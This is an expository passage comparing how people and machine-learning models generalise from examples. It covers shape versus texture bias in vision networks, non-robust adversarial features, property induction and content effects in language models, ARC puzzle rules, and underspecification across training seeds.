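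Their formula also gives only an upper limit on a rule's probability, so complex rules are always improbable, but simple ones can be improbable too. A well-known example is parity, the rule that the answer is yes when an odd number of features are present. It takes one sentence to state and a very short program to compute, yet standard networks have trouble learning it from examples because changing any single feature reverses the answer.

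Even when a rule is simple for both people and neural networks, a person may reject it. Suppose the doctors at the skin clinic draw an ink ring around every mole that worries them. The rule "flag any picture with ink" would then fit the training photographs very well, and it is much simpler than any rule about the moles themselves. A medical student who noticed the ink would not conclude that it is a symptom, because she knows who drew the rings and why. A network could not learn this from the photographs.

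*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* generalises this worry. It accepts that preferring simple solutions is usually sensible, but argues that problems such as vision, which took evolution millions of years to solve and have puzzled engineers for decades, are unlikely to have trivial solutions. A simple rule that seems to solve such a problem probably depends on a superficial feature of the training data. The paper proposes using a small network to detect these shortcuts, because if even a small network does well, the data may contain one. This reason for distrusting simple rules depends on knowing how hard the problem is, and someone has to supply that knowledge to the algorithm.

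### Shape and texture

Photographs allow a more direct comparison between networks and people. Most cats in photographs have both the outline and the fur of a cat, so a learner could classify them by either. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) separated the two in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used a program that repaints one picture in the style of another to make 1,280 images, each with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin.

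People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and then clicked on one of 16 categories. They were told there was no right or wrong answer. Four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet classified the same images. Among answers that matched one of the two objects, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The networks chose it much less often, from 17.2% for VGG-16 to 42.9% for AlexNet. ResNet-50, a standard network in this research, chose it 22.1% of the time.

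Most ImageNet pictures can be classified without relying on shape. Geirhos and colleagues tested a modified ResNet-50 that could only combine evidence from patches 9 pixels square, too small to show the outline of most objects. Its first five guesses still included the correct category for 70% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary network. Local detail was therefore enough for most of the pictures, and a network could learn to classify them without finding the rule that people would have used.

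The researchers then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the object. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures chose the shape 81% of the time, so the network's design does not prevent it from learning about shape. But the result doesn't show that the researchers changed which rule the network prefers when both fit, because only the shape rule, the one people would choose, fit the repainted pictures.

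### Newer measurements

Later researchers have found problems with this test. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the repainting program spread the texture over the background as well as the object, which gave texture an advantage in networks that add up evidence from the whole image. The human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have nudged them toward shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the background texture raised the shape scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted pictures had.

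Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time from 800 photographs in the same 16 categories, instead of putting different kinds in conflict. They cut each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt the object's overall shape, and used a 6-by-6 grid to disrupt the shapes of its parts as well. They smoothed away texture with a filter that keeps edges fairly sharp, and removed colour by converting pictures to greyscale. Twenty people and twelve networks then classified the altered pictures. The table gives their accuracy as a percentage of their accuracy on the originals.

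| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

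Shuffling small pieces of an image leaves most of its texture intact, so a network that relied mainly on texture should have kept most of its accuracy. ResNet-50 with basic training kept only 27.6%. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mostly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel. ResNet-50 kept 61.8% when trained with a modern recipe, so much of the basic version's difference from people came from how its builders trained it. CLIP, which learns from pictures and their captions, was closest to people in nearly every comparison.

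The exact figures may not be reliable. The researchers chose most of the photographs because a ResNet-50 classified them with very high confidence. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces, and some modern training recipes include similar distortions, which may have helped those networks on the test. This test measures how much a network needs a cue, whereas the original, by Geirhos and colleagues, measured which cue a network follows when two conflict. A network could need local shape to recognise ordinary cats and still classify a cat with elephant skin as an elephant.

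In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) raise the further problem that many of the original images are hard to recognise. They asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures in them. Agreement between the answers was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When the researchers let convolutional networks choose from all 1,000 ImageNet categories, instead of only the 16 in the test, the first guess matched the shape 4% of the time, the texture 21% of the time, and neither about three-quarters of the time.

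The original score doesn't show this, because it counts only the answers that match one of the two objects. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same shape score, 80%, as one that recognises 80% of shapes and 20% of textures. Kim and colleagues made 6,000 clearer images, each containing only a shape or only a texture, from categories that people can easily recognise by one or the other. They also gave partial credit based on the right answer's rank, so second place scored 1/2 and hundredth place 1/100. On this test, a standard ResNet-50 had almost no preference, with a texture share of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the original images.

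They also tested three versions of OpenCLIP, which learns from captioned pictures like CLIP, and three of DINOv2, which learns from pictures without captions. All six showed a statistically significant preference for shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that guiding a network with language moved it from texture toward shape on a small set of images in which the two conflicted. Captions may well help, since people write them and mostly describe objects, but the DINOv2 results suggest they are not necessary.

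Kim and colleagues judged their test partly by whether it gave the results they expected from each training method, so its agreement with those expectations is weak evidence that it is right. The new images also never set shape against texture, so they can't show which a network would follow when the two conflict. Together, the newer studies make it hard to argue that convolutional networks have a fixed preference for texture that people lack. The original finding that people and ImageNet networks answered very differently on the same images still stands, though the images and the icons probably exaggerated the difference.

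The features a network relies on also depend on the subject matter of its images. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks, with the same basic recipe, on medical images and on aerial and satellite pictures. Removing colour hurt the medical networks much more than it hurt networks trained on everyday photographs, and reducing texture hurt the aerial and satellite ones most. Neither kind of reliance is obviously a mistake, since colour matters to a doctor looking at a rash and a field of wheat has no characteristic outline. Burgert and colleagues cite a warning by Adriano Lucieri and others that pushing a skin-lesion classifier to rely on shape, because people recognise everyday objects that way, could make it worse.

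### Patterns people cannot see

People can see both shape and texture, but in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue that networks also use patterns people cannot see. They were trying to explain adversarial examples, which are pictures altered so slightly that they look unchanged to a person but a network classifies them differently. Many researchers had treated these as malfunctions.

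Their experiment begins with an ordinary trained network. The researchers take a photograph of a dog, pick another category at random, such as "cat", and adjust the pixels very slightly until the network classifies the picture as a cat. The picture still looks like a dog to a person, but they label it "cat" and add it to a new training set. They repeat this for the other photographs, so the labels in the new set look scrambled to people.

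Next they train a fresh network on this set and test it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. It classifies them much better than chance, even though its training labels look meaningless. By contrast, the network that Zhang and colleagues trained did no better than guessing after it had learned random labels. Only the slight adjustments connected the training pictures to their labels, so the new network must have learned patterns from the adjustments that also occur in real photographs of cats.

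In a second, clearer version of the experiment, the researchers choose the new category by a fixed scheme, so that, for example, every dog becomes a "cat". A network that relied on what people can see would learn to call dogs cats and would misclassify ordinary photographs of dogs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) explains that the network can use both visible and invisible patterns in this version, and that the two lead to different answers for an ordinary photograph. The new network still did better than chance on ordinary photographs, so it had learned the invisible patterns even though the visible ones also fitted the training labels.

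Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns non-robust features. They are highly predictive, but a tiny change to the picture can reverse them. People set the standard for robustness here by deciding which changes are too small to matter. If a network's only objective is to predict labels, nothing pushes it to follow that standard unless its builders put it into the training.

Some of what the second network learned may be quirks copied from the first, which guided every adjustment, but a quirk with no relation to real cats would not have helped with unaltered photographs. There is better evidence for another limit on the claim, that not every adversarial example works this way. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* distinguishes samples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which fool a network without adding or removing any predictive pattern. The two-network experiment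 shows that invisible predictive patterns exist, but not how many adversarial examples depend on them.

In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner asks whether these patterns are real regularities that people cannot see or artefacts of how the pictures and networks work. Both are possible. Many flowers have real markings in ultraviolet light that bees can see but people cannot. Bright stars in some telescope photographs have four sharp spikes, which are an artefact of the struts that hold the telescope's mirror. The spikes still help to distinguish stars from galaxies, because a galaxy is usually too spread out to produce them clearly.

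Predicting well within one collection of pictures cannot separate these cases. A network that used the spikes would do very well on held-out pictures from the same telescope but could fail on pictures from a telescope without struts. Ilyas and colleagues tested on ordinary photographs from the same sources as those behind the altered training set, so their result is compatible with either answer. Researchers could check whether a pattern still predicts the label when the cameras, the file compression and the people who collected the pictures all change. If it does, the remaining objection would be that people can't see the pattern, which is a limit of human eyesight. An artefact can also be useful to someone who knows what produces it, as astronomers do with the spikes, but nobody understands most of the patterns in a trained network that well.

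The comparison with human induction is also hardest to make here. In the number game, people and a learning algorithm could consider the same candidate rules and weigh them differently. In this case, the network also considers rules about patterns people can't see, and some of those rules predict well. A person can't prefer a rule about shape to one of these rules if the second never occurs to them.

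### Training on human similarity judgments

If networks don't develop human preferences on their own, builders can try to instil them through training. According to Burgert and colleagues, a 2023 study by Lukas Muttenthaler and others found that agreement with human concepts depends more on what a model learns from than on its size.

Muttenthaler and a larger group tried to supply the missing information in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025). Their starting point was a set of human answers to an odd-one-out task, in which people see three pictures and pick the one that fits least well with the others. A vision model represents each picture as a list of numbers, from which one can calculate a similarity $s_{ij}$ for any two pictures $i$ and $j$. The standard way to turn similarities into a prediction is to say that people will keep pictures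 1 and 2 together, and reject picture 3, with probability

$$\frac{e^{s_{12}}}{e^{s_{12}} + e^{s_{13}} + e^{s_{23}}}.$$

Suppose a dog and a wolf have a similarity of 2, and each has a similarity of 0 to a car. The formula then predicts that about 79% of people will reject the car. If nearly everyone rejects it, training can raise the similarity between the dog and the wolf or lower their similarity to the car.

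People can judge only a small fraction of the possible trios, so the researchers first adjusted one model, the teacher, to reproduce the human answers. They then used the teacher to generate answers for many more pictures, and trained other vision models to match those answers. They were especially interested in levels of abstraction, some of which ordinary vision models captured poorly. People group two breeds of dog together, then group dogs with other animals, and at a broader level separate animals from vehicles.

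After this training, the models agreed better with people on a range of similarity tasks, including new human judgments at several levels of abstraction, and matched people's uncertainty better. They also did better on various ordinary machine-learning tasks, including some with pictures unlike those in training. Human judgments therefore seem to contain information that is useful for prediction and that the models had not extracted from their original data.

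The method limits this gain. Most of the answers in the larger collection came from the teacher, so the other models also learned its mistakes about people. Similarity judgments also don't show which rule a person used. Someone who groups a dog with a wolf may be going by shape, fur or knowledge of biology, and a model can give the same answer by using a pattern that people can't see. To find out which rule the trained models use, researchers would have to test them on pictures with conflicting cues, like those of Geirhos and colleagues, or on invisibly altered pictures, like those of Ilyas and colleagues.

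Training may be able to imitate human experience instead of human answers. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) proposes training models on pictures that change as a child's maturing vision does, and claims that this leads them to rely on shape. If that holds up on the newer tests, it would suggest that some of people's preference for shape comes from the order in which they learn to see.

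People's judgments of similarity also change with context. Ilievski and colleagues cite work by the linguist William Labov in which people might call the same drinking vessel a bowl if they imagined soup in it and a vase if they imagined flowers. A model that gives each pair of pictures a single similarity score can only average over such changes. An average of everyday judgments could also mislead a specialist's model, because two skin moles that most people would group together may need opposite treatment.

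## Do language models trained on human writing generalise as people do?

Vision models needed extra training before they matched people's judgments of similarity. Language models' ordinary training data already includes human judgments, because the models learn to predict text that people wrote. When a language model answers as a person would, it may be reproducing a conclusion that someone already wrote down, or it may share the preferences that lead people to new conclusions.

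A model that outputs "no" when a user asks whether penguins can fly could be repeating a fact found on thousands of web pages. But if the user makes up an enzyme, tells the model that robins have it, and asks whether sparrows or whales are more likely to have it too, no web page contains the answer. Most people would choose sparrows, and a model that does the same has generalised from robins as they would.

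However, psychologists have published questions much like this one for decades, along with people's answers, so an experimenter needs new questions here, as in the number game. The evidence must also fit more than one answer, or there is no preference to measure. A model could match people on a single question by luck, so the experimenter should vary the evidence in ways that change people's answers and check whether the model's answers change too.

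A model could pass this test and still have learned its preferences from the text. A child who grows up among birdwatchers learns many facts about robins, but also learns to expect related birds to be alike, and only that expectation helps with a bird nobody has mentioned.

### Extending a property to another animal

Psychologists call the inference from robins to sparrows property induction. *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* (Han, Ransom and colleagues, 2023) compared people with two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the first experiment, 110 people saw pairs of arguments and chose the stronger one. One argument might go from "robins have property P" to "all birds have property P", and the other might start from penguins instead. The researchers made 792 pairs about mammals, birds and vehicles to test eleven patterns that earlier psychologists had described.

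People preferred arguments whose premise was about a similar animal or a typical member of the group, and arguments with narrower conclusions. GPT-4 did the same in all three subject areas. GPT-3.5 mostly did not, and often seemed to respond to the order in which the arguments appeared.

GPT-4 judged arguments differently from people when an extra premise came from a different group. Someone who hears that flies have a property may become less confident that bees have it after hearing that orangutans have it too. People showed this pattern for birds and vehicles, though not clearly for mammals. GPT-4 strongly preferred the argument with the extra premise for all three, and its written reasons often included the claim that more examples make a conclusion stronger.

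An older psychological theory, the similarity-coverage model, predicts the human pattern. If $P$ is the set of animals in the premises, $c$ the animal in the conclusion and $s$ a measure of similarity, the strength of the argument is

$$\alpha \max_{p \in P} s(p,c) + \frac{1-\alpha}{|C|}\sum_{c' \in C} \max_{p \in P} s(p,c').$$

Here $C$ is the smallest category that contains all the animals mentioned, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term measures how similar the conclusion is to the nearest premise, and the second measures how well the premises represent the whole category. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5, the similarity between flies and bees is 0.8, and the average similarity of insects to flies is 0.6. The argument from flies to bees then has a strength of 0.7. Adding orangutans as a premise leaves the first term unchanged but widens $C$ to all animals. If the average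 similarity of animals to the nearer of flies and orangutans is 0.4, the strength falls to 0.6.

This can't be the whole explanation if people also find "tigers and lions have it" a weaker reason than "tigers have it" for concluding that all mammals have it. The category is the same in both arguments, and an extra premise can't lower any of the maxima. Han and colleagues suggest that people assume a helpful speaker chose the examples. A speaker with all mammals in mind would be unlikely to pick two big cats. The size principle in the number game also depends on how the examples were chosen, and GPT-4 may have failed to account for this.

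In a second experiment, 610 people rated single arguments from 0 to 100. When the conclusion was about one kind of animal or vehicle, GPT-4 predicted the ratings nearly as well as the similarity-coverage model, which used human similarity ratings. For arguments from one mammal to all mammals, GPT-4's ratings did not correlate with people's. The researchers suspect that OpenAI's later training, which discouraged unfounded claims, made GPT-4 less likely to draw such broad conclusions.

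These models are now old, and the researchers picked the prompt on which GPT-4 did best, so the match may be somewhat overstated. They used an unnamed property, but the animals were real, and the training text would have contained a great deal about which animals are alike.

### Facts about invented things

Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, removed that source of help by inventing both the names and their properties. They arranged eight names, such as "ruper", in a hidden family tree with two groups of four, each split into two pairs. Names in the same pair shared more properties, such as "chubbles bragely", than names in different groups, but no sentence mentioned a group or a pair.

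The researchers took partly trained language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and continued training them on ordinary text. For a while they mixed in sentences, about 2–4% of the text, that gave each name its properties. One member of a pair had an extra property that the text never gave its partner. After training, the models assigned the partner a higher probability of having this property than of having properties of names outside the pair. The difference disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment without the shared properties.

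The models can't have copied these conclusions, because nobody had drawn them. So learning to predict the next word can produce a preference for extending properties to similar things, though what counted as similar depended entirely on the text. When the researchers then trained models on a conflicting tree with the same names, the old preference faded and a weaker new one replaced it. If a language model's property induction resembles a person's, this is at least partly because human writers describe the world in human categories.

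With the same amount of text, larger models showed a weaker preference. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that a large model can memorise the separate facts so quickly that it gains little from grouping the names, and they confirmed that the larger models memorised faster. Additional ordinary training beforehand strengthened the preference. Since the most capable systems are both larger and trained more, the experiment doesn't show which effect would be stronger in them.

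How a fact is worded also affects how far people generalise it. Children of four and older are most willing to believe that a new bear has a property if they hear that all bears have it, less willing if they hear that "bears" have it, and least willing if they hear that some bears do. Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026), in *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, repeated this experiment with models that process both images and text. Two of the ten models they considered passed initial tests of whether they could reliably recognise animals and handle the words "all" and "some", and both showed the same order as the children. Their internal representations also grouped "every bear" with "all bears", so the result doesn't seem to come from surface wording alone. However, human writing contains many uses of these phrases, and a model could learn the order from them without giving each phrase the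 same weight as people do.

### One number

The number game allows a more detailed comparison, because Tenenbaum's model separates the rules people consider plausible from the way they weigh examples. In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) gave 255 sets of examples to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model released in 2024. Reasoning models are language models trained to work through intermediate steps before answering. For each set, they asked the model whether each number from 1 to 100 belonged to the same concept, and compared its answers with those of people in an earlier study.

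With three examples, people and o1-mini both tended to settle on a mathematical rule, but with only one they behaved very differently. After the number 15, people treated both nearby numbers and multiples of five as possible matches, while o1-mini mostly accepted only 15. On a scale where 0 means identical answers, people's answers differed from those of Tenenbaum's model by 0.36 on average, and o1-mini's by 0.56.

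A different calculation fitted o1-mini better, with a difference of 0.42. It selects whichever rule makes the examples most probable, regardless of how plausible the rule was beforehand. Given the example 15, it selects the range on Tenenbaum's list that starts and ends at 15, because that rule makes the example certain, whereas "multiples of five" gives it a probability of 1 in 20. A person would find that range a very strange rule for a game. The calculation fitted people badly, with a difference of 0.66.

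So o1-mini weighed the evidence with too little of the background expectation that people bring to it. The instructions could be partly responsible, though. Bazigaran and Sohn told the model little more than to answer yes or no, and a volunteer in a psychology experiment would assume the experimenter wanted a guess. A few other models of the period that they tested gave even less systematic answers. Newer models might behave differently.

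### Believable answers and probable ones

People's expectations also influence their answers to problems of pure logic. For example, this argument sounds fine but is invalid: all doctors own phones, and some people who own phones play chess, so some doctors play chess. The chess players might not include any doctors. The flaw is easier to see if we replace "play chess" with "are toddlers". Psychologists call this influence of subject matter a content effect.

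In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) wrote new problems of this kind and gave them to people and five language models, including GPT-3.5. People and models were both more accurate when the believable answer was also the logical one. Their most common mistake was to accept an invalid argument with a believable conclusion. Models also tended to get the same problems wrong as people did, even among problems of the same type.

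The researchers found a similar effect in a harder task. Participants see four cards and choose which to turn over to check a rule. If the rule is "a card with D on one side has 3 on the other" and the cards show D, F, 3 and 7, the right choices are D and 7, but many people choose D and 3. They do better with a familiar rule, such as "anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21", when the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. Realistic rules helped people and three of the five models by a statistically significant amount. On an easy task, which only required completing sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then…", content made no detectable difference to accuracy.

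These are problems of deduction, but they show that people and models can share a bias even on new questions. It's less clear that the bias has the same cause in both. A language model learns to produce probable text, and people write far more sentences they believe than sentences they don't. A believable conclusion is therefore more probable to begin with, whatever the premises are.

*Embers of Autoregression* gives a reason to take this explanation seriously. In this 2023 paper, R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues argued that a language model's errors reflect the task of predicting the next word. One of their tests was a cipher that replaces each letter with the one thirteen places later in the alphabet, so that "cat" becomes "png". The method of decoding is the same for any message, but models made more mistakes when the correct answer was an improbable string of words. A person decoding letter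 by letter does the same work either way, but might guess the end of a familiar proverb. McCoy and colleagues also found it remarkable that a system trained to predict words could decode the cipher at all.

Experimenters could separate the effect of probable wording from that of believability by using conclusions for which the two conflict. "Pigs can fly" is a common phrase that nobody believes, while a dull truth in unusual words is believable but improbable as text. If a model accepted bad arguments for the first kind of conclusion more often than for the second, it would not share the human bias towards believable conclusions, even though it usually makes the same mistakes as people.

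*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that people and language models are more alike than this, because people's reasoning is less abstract than it seems. For example, people can state the rule for telling odd numbers from even ones, yet they are slow to classify 798 as even and often call it odd. Studies of the internal workings of language models suggest that the models don't rely on subject matter alone either. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Kim and others (not the team that retested the shape and texture images), which found that language models learn a way of reasoning that is independent of content but entangled with knowledge about the world. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) adds that the interference with this reasoning comes from separate components of the network that encode beliefs.

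Builders can also train the bias away. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models as Soft Reasoners* (2024) reports that further training on arguments with made-up words removed the content effect, while showing models worked examples in the prompt did not. People seem harder to retrain. In a study cited by Lampinen and colleagues, even academic mathematicians got the abstract card problem right less than half the time.

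### Rules for coloured grids

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet published a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. The solver must work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. Chollet wanted the puzzles to depend on ideas that people share from early in life, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. ARC suits this question because each puzzle has its own rule, and the examples never rule out every alternative rule.

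Scores rose quickly. The best program in a 2024 contest solved about 54% of the hidden puzzles. Soon afterwards, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 88% of a different hidden set at its highest setting. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports that reasoning models have since exceeded human performance on the original collection. But solvers are scored only on whether their grids are correct, and they can produce a correct grid by following a rule that no person would have chosen.

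Beger and colleagues therefore asked models to state their rules as well. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 easier puzzles built around concepts such as "inside and outside". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) had reported that GPT-4 scored only 25% on these puzzles. Beger's team judged whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the examples, or wrong. The table shows the results, in per cent, when the models received the grids as text and could run code.

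| | Grids correct | Share of correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | about 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | about 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | about 19 |
| People | 73.0 | about 7 |

In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. Its rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer for the new grid. The model could use colour numbers because the text version represented each colour by a digit from 0 to 9. Someone looking at red and blue squares has no reason to rank one colour below the other. As in Goodman's riddle, the choice between the two rules depended on the learner's vocabulary.

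The comparison is also unequal because people saw pictures and the models saw digits. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people given digits might take the same shortcuts, but nobody has tested this. They also could not classify about 19% of the rules behind people's correct grids, often because the participant's writing was unclear. If all of those rules had been unintended, the human figure would be about 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true gap is less certain than it appears in the table.

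When given pictures instead of text, o3 got only 29.2% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles, so it evidently found some rules that it could not apply. A stated rule may not be the one a model used, but the stated rules agreed with the grids in more than 90% of the cases the researchers checked, whether or not the grids were correct.

Giving a solver more grids is a more direct way to find out which rule it follows. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. They tested eight open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, and two smaller models they trained from scratch. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right. No model got all ten right on more than 24% of the puzzles.

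If Qwen's mistakes had been spread evenly and independently over all the grids, it would have completed only $0.635^{10}$, or about 1%, of the puzzles. If it had either applied the right rule perfectly or got every grid wrong, it would have completed about 63%. The actual result lies between these, so on the puzzles it did not complete, it got about half the grids right on average. An unintended rule that often gives the right answer would produce this pattern, but so would the right rule applied carelessly, as people also do. Mondorf and colleagues left out the leading commercial systems, so their scores don't show the limit of current models.

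They also found that the models' internal representations of two puzzles were similar when the puzzles involved the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, even if their rules were quite different. The 16 concepts that the human designers had used to organise the puzzles mattered less. People may also think mostly about the operation while solving a puzzle, so this doesn't show that the models solve them in an unhuman way.

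### Passing on human preferences deliberately

Language models already have some preferences that suit human language. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) cites an experiment in which models learned English more easily than artificial, "impossible" variants of it. But the paper doesn't claim that models share all of people's biases, and models need far more text than a child hears. Some researchers have therefore tried to build human preferences into models from the start.

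McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors*, began with a Bayesian model of language learning that, like Tenenbaum's model of the number game, has an explicit prior. Such models learn from few examples but are hard to apply to ordinary text, whereas neural networks handle ordinary text but need many examples. The researchers used the prior to generate many small artificial languages and trained a network to learn each one from a few sentences. They adjusted the network's starting connection strengths until it could learn a new language of this kind quickly. The network thus acquired the prior from the generated languages rather than from a formula.

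The resulting network learned formal patterns from a small number of examples, as the Bayesian model does. It could also learn English syntax from ordinary text, and did better than a standard network on recursion, in which phrases contain other phrases of the same kind. Its preferences came from people indirectly, since McCoy and Griffiths transferred a theory of how people learn, and any mistake in that theory would carry over to the network.

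The practice may also transfer something other than a prior. *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (2026) cites a paper whose title describes the alternative as "neural mechanisms rather than Bayesian priors". For instance, practice on artificial languages might give a network a way to count, which would speed up learning of any pattern that involves counting. An experimenter could test this by showing the network examples that fit two patterns that both require counting, only one of which the prior favours. A network that had acquired the prior should choose the favoured pattern.

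Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni also trained a network on many different small languages, and it developed human-like habits, such as assuming that a new word refers to something that doesn't yet have a name. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) found that models with only ordinary training could retrieve stored examples but did not form general principles of word learning. Practice on many varied problems may therefore matter more than the amount of text.

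Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) built Centaur by further training Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, on the results of 160 psychology experiments written out as text. The data contain more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. Centaur predicted people's behaviour better than the specialised models that psychologists had designed for the individual tasks. The researchers first presented it as a unified model of human cognition, but softened this claim in the published version.

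Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, objects that Centaur moves toward a unified model of behaviour "sans cognition". *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) likewise questions whether matching people's choices shows that a model shares the mechanisms behind them. The training objective supports this objection, because cross-entropy rewards a model for matching how often people make each choice, however it does so.

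A defender of Centaur could reply that its predictions still contain information about people that the specialised models missed, and that psychologists could use its successes to find out what those models missed. This seems right, but it makes Centaur a tool for building a theory of human thought rather than a theory itself.

A language model might match people's answers on familiar tasks without sharing the limits that produced them, so its answers may differ from theirs on new tasks. Most people who hear a list of twenty digits can't repeat it, because they forget most of it. A language model has the whole list in its input and can copy it, so to match people's answers it has to learn when to make mistakes. It might do this very well for lists of the lengths psychologists normally use, but nothing in its design forces it to fail on a longer list, or on a new task that depends on the same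 human limit.

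## What does a good test score show about performance under new conditions?

A test that uses only lists of the usual length would not show whether a language model matches people on longer ones. The hospital that buys the skin classifier has the same problem when it infers that its pictures will resemble the clinic's. However, researchers have checked many first-tier inferences like this one after the fact, by testing models on data from one source and then on data from another.

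### Equal scores, different models

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on the same ImageNet photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets the chance elements of training, such as the starting connection strengths. On ordinary held-out photographs they did about equally well, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs the average fell to 19.7%, and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's rank on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its rank on the pixelated ones.

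The researchers call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that have about the same held-out accuracy but behave differently under other conditions. This is underdetermination at the testing stage. When several rules fit the training examples, builders normally use the held-out test set to choose between them. But the test set comes from the same source as the training examples, so the rules may fit it equally well too.

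A simple model of an epidemic shows how this can happen. It has two unknowns: $\beta$, the rate at which an infected person infects others at the start, and $D$, the number of days a person stays infectious. In the first weeks hardly anyone is immune, and infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. Early case counts therefore reveal this difference but not the two separate values. If infections grow at 0.2 a day, then $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ fits the counts, and so does $\beta = 0.7$ with $D = 2$. The largest share of the population infected at one time is

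$$1 - \frac{1 + \ln(\beta D)}{\beta D},$$

which is about 30% for the first pair of values and 4.5% for the second. In their own simulation, D'Amour and colleagues got peaks that differed by orders of magnitude, depending on the value of $D$ from which the search started. Holding out some of the early counts as a test would not help, because both versions predict them equally well. Data on how long patients stay infectious would.

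Some failures under new conditions have a different cause. In 2019, Winkler and others reported that a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on surgical ink markings, much like the imagined network that flagged any picture with ink. Ink predicted the label in that dataset, so every well-trained copy should have the same fault. With the pixelated photographs, by contrast, some copies did better than others without losing accuracy on ordinary ones. When copies differ like this, builders can train several, test each one under changed conditions and keep the best. That wouldn't fix the reliance on ink, so builders would have to change the data or accept a lower score on the original test.

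D'Amour and colleagues found underspecification in language models too. They trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to judge how similar two sentences are in meaning. Each version's scores had a correlation of between 0.87 and 0.90 with human judgments. But the versions differed greatly in how strongly they associated professions with women or men. The correlation between a version's associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

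### A new camera and a new hospital

The same researchers trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on pictures from a type of camera that was missing from the training data. Accuracy varied more between copies on the new camera than on the standard test. Two of the copies also had nearly identical calibration on the familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one. A model is well calibrated if, for instance, 80% of the patients to whom it gives an 80% probability of disease have it.

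A common safety measure is to have a model decline to answer when its uncertainty is too high. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, point out that a doctor wants to know how certain a prediction is for one patient, as well as how accurate the model is on average. But they also warn that calibration is hard to achieve if the way data are produced changes between training and use. A new camera is such a change, so a model may answer confidently for the patients where it should decline.

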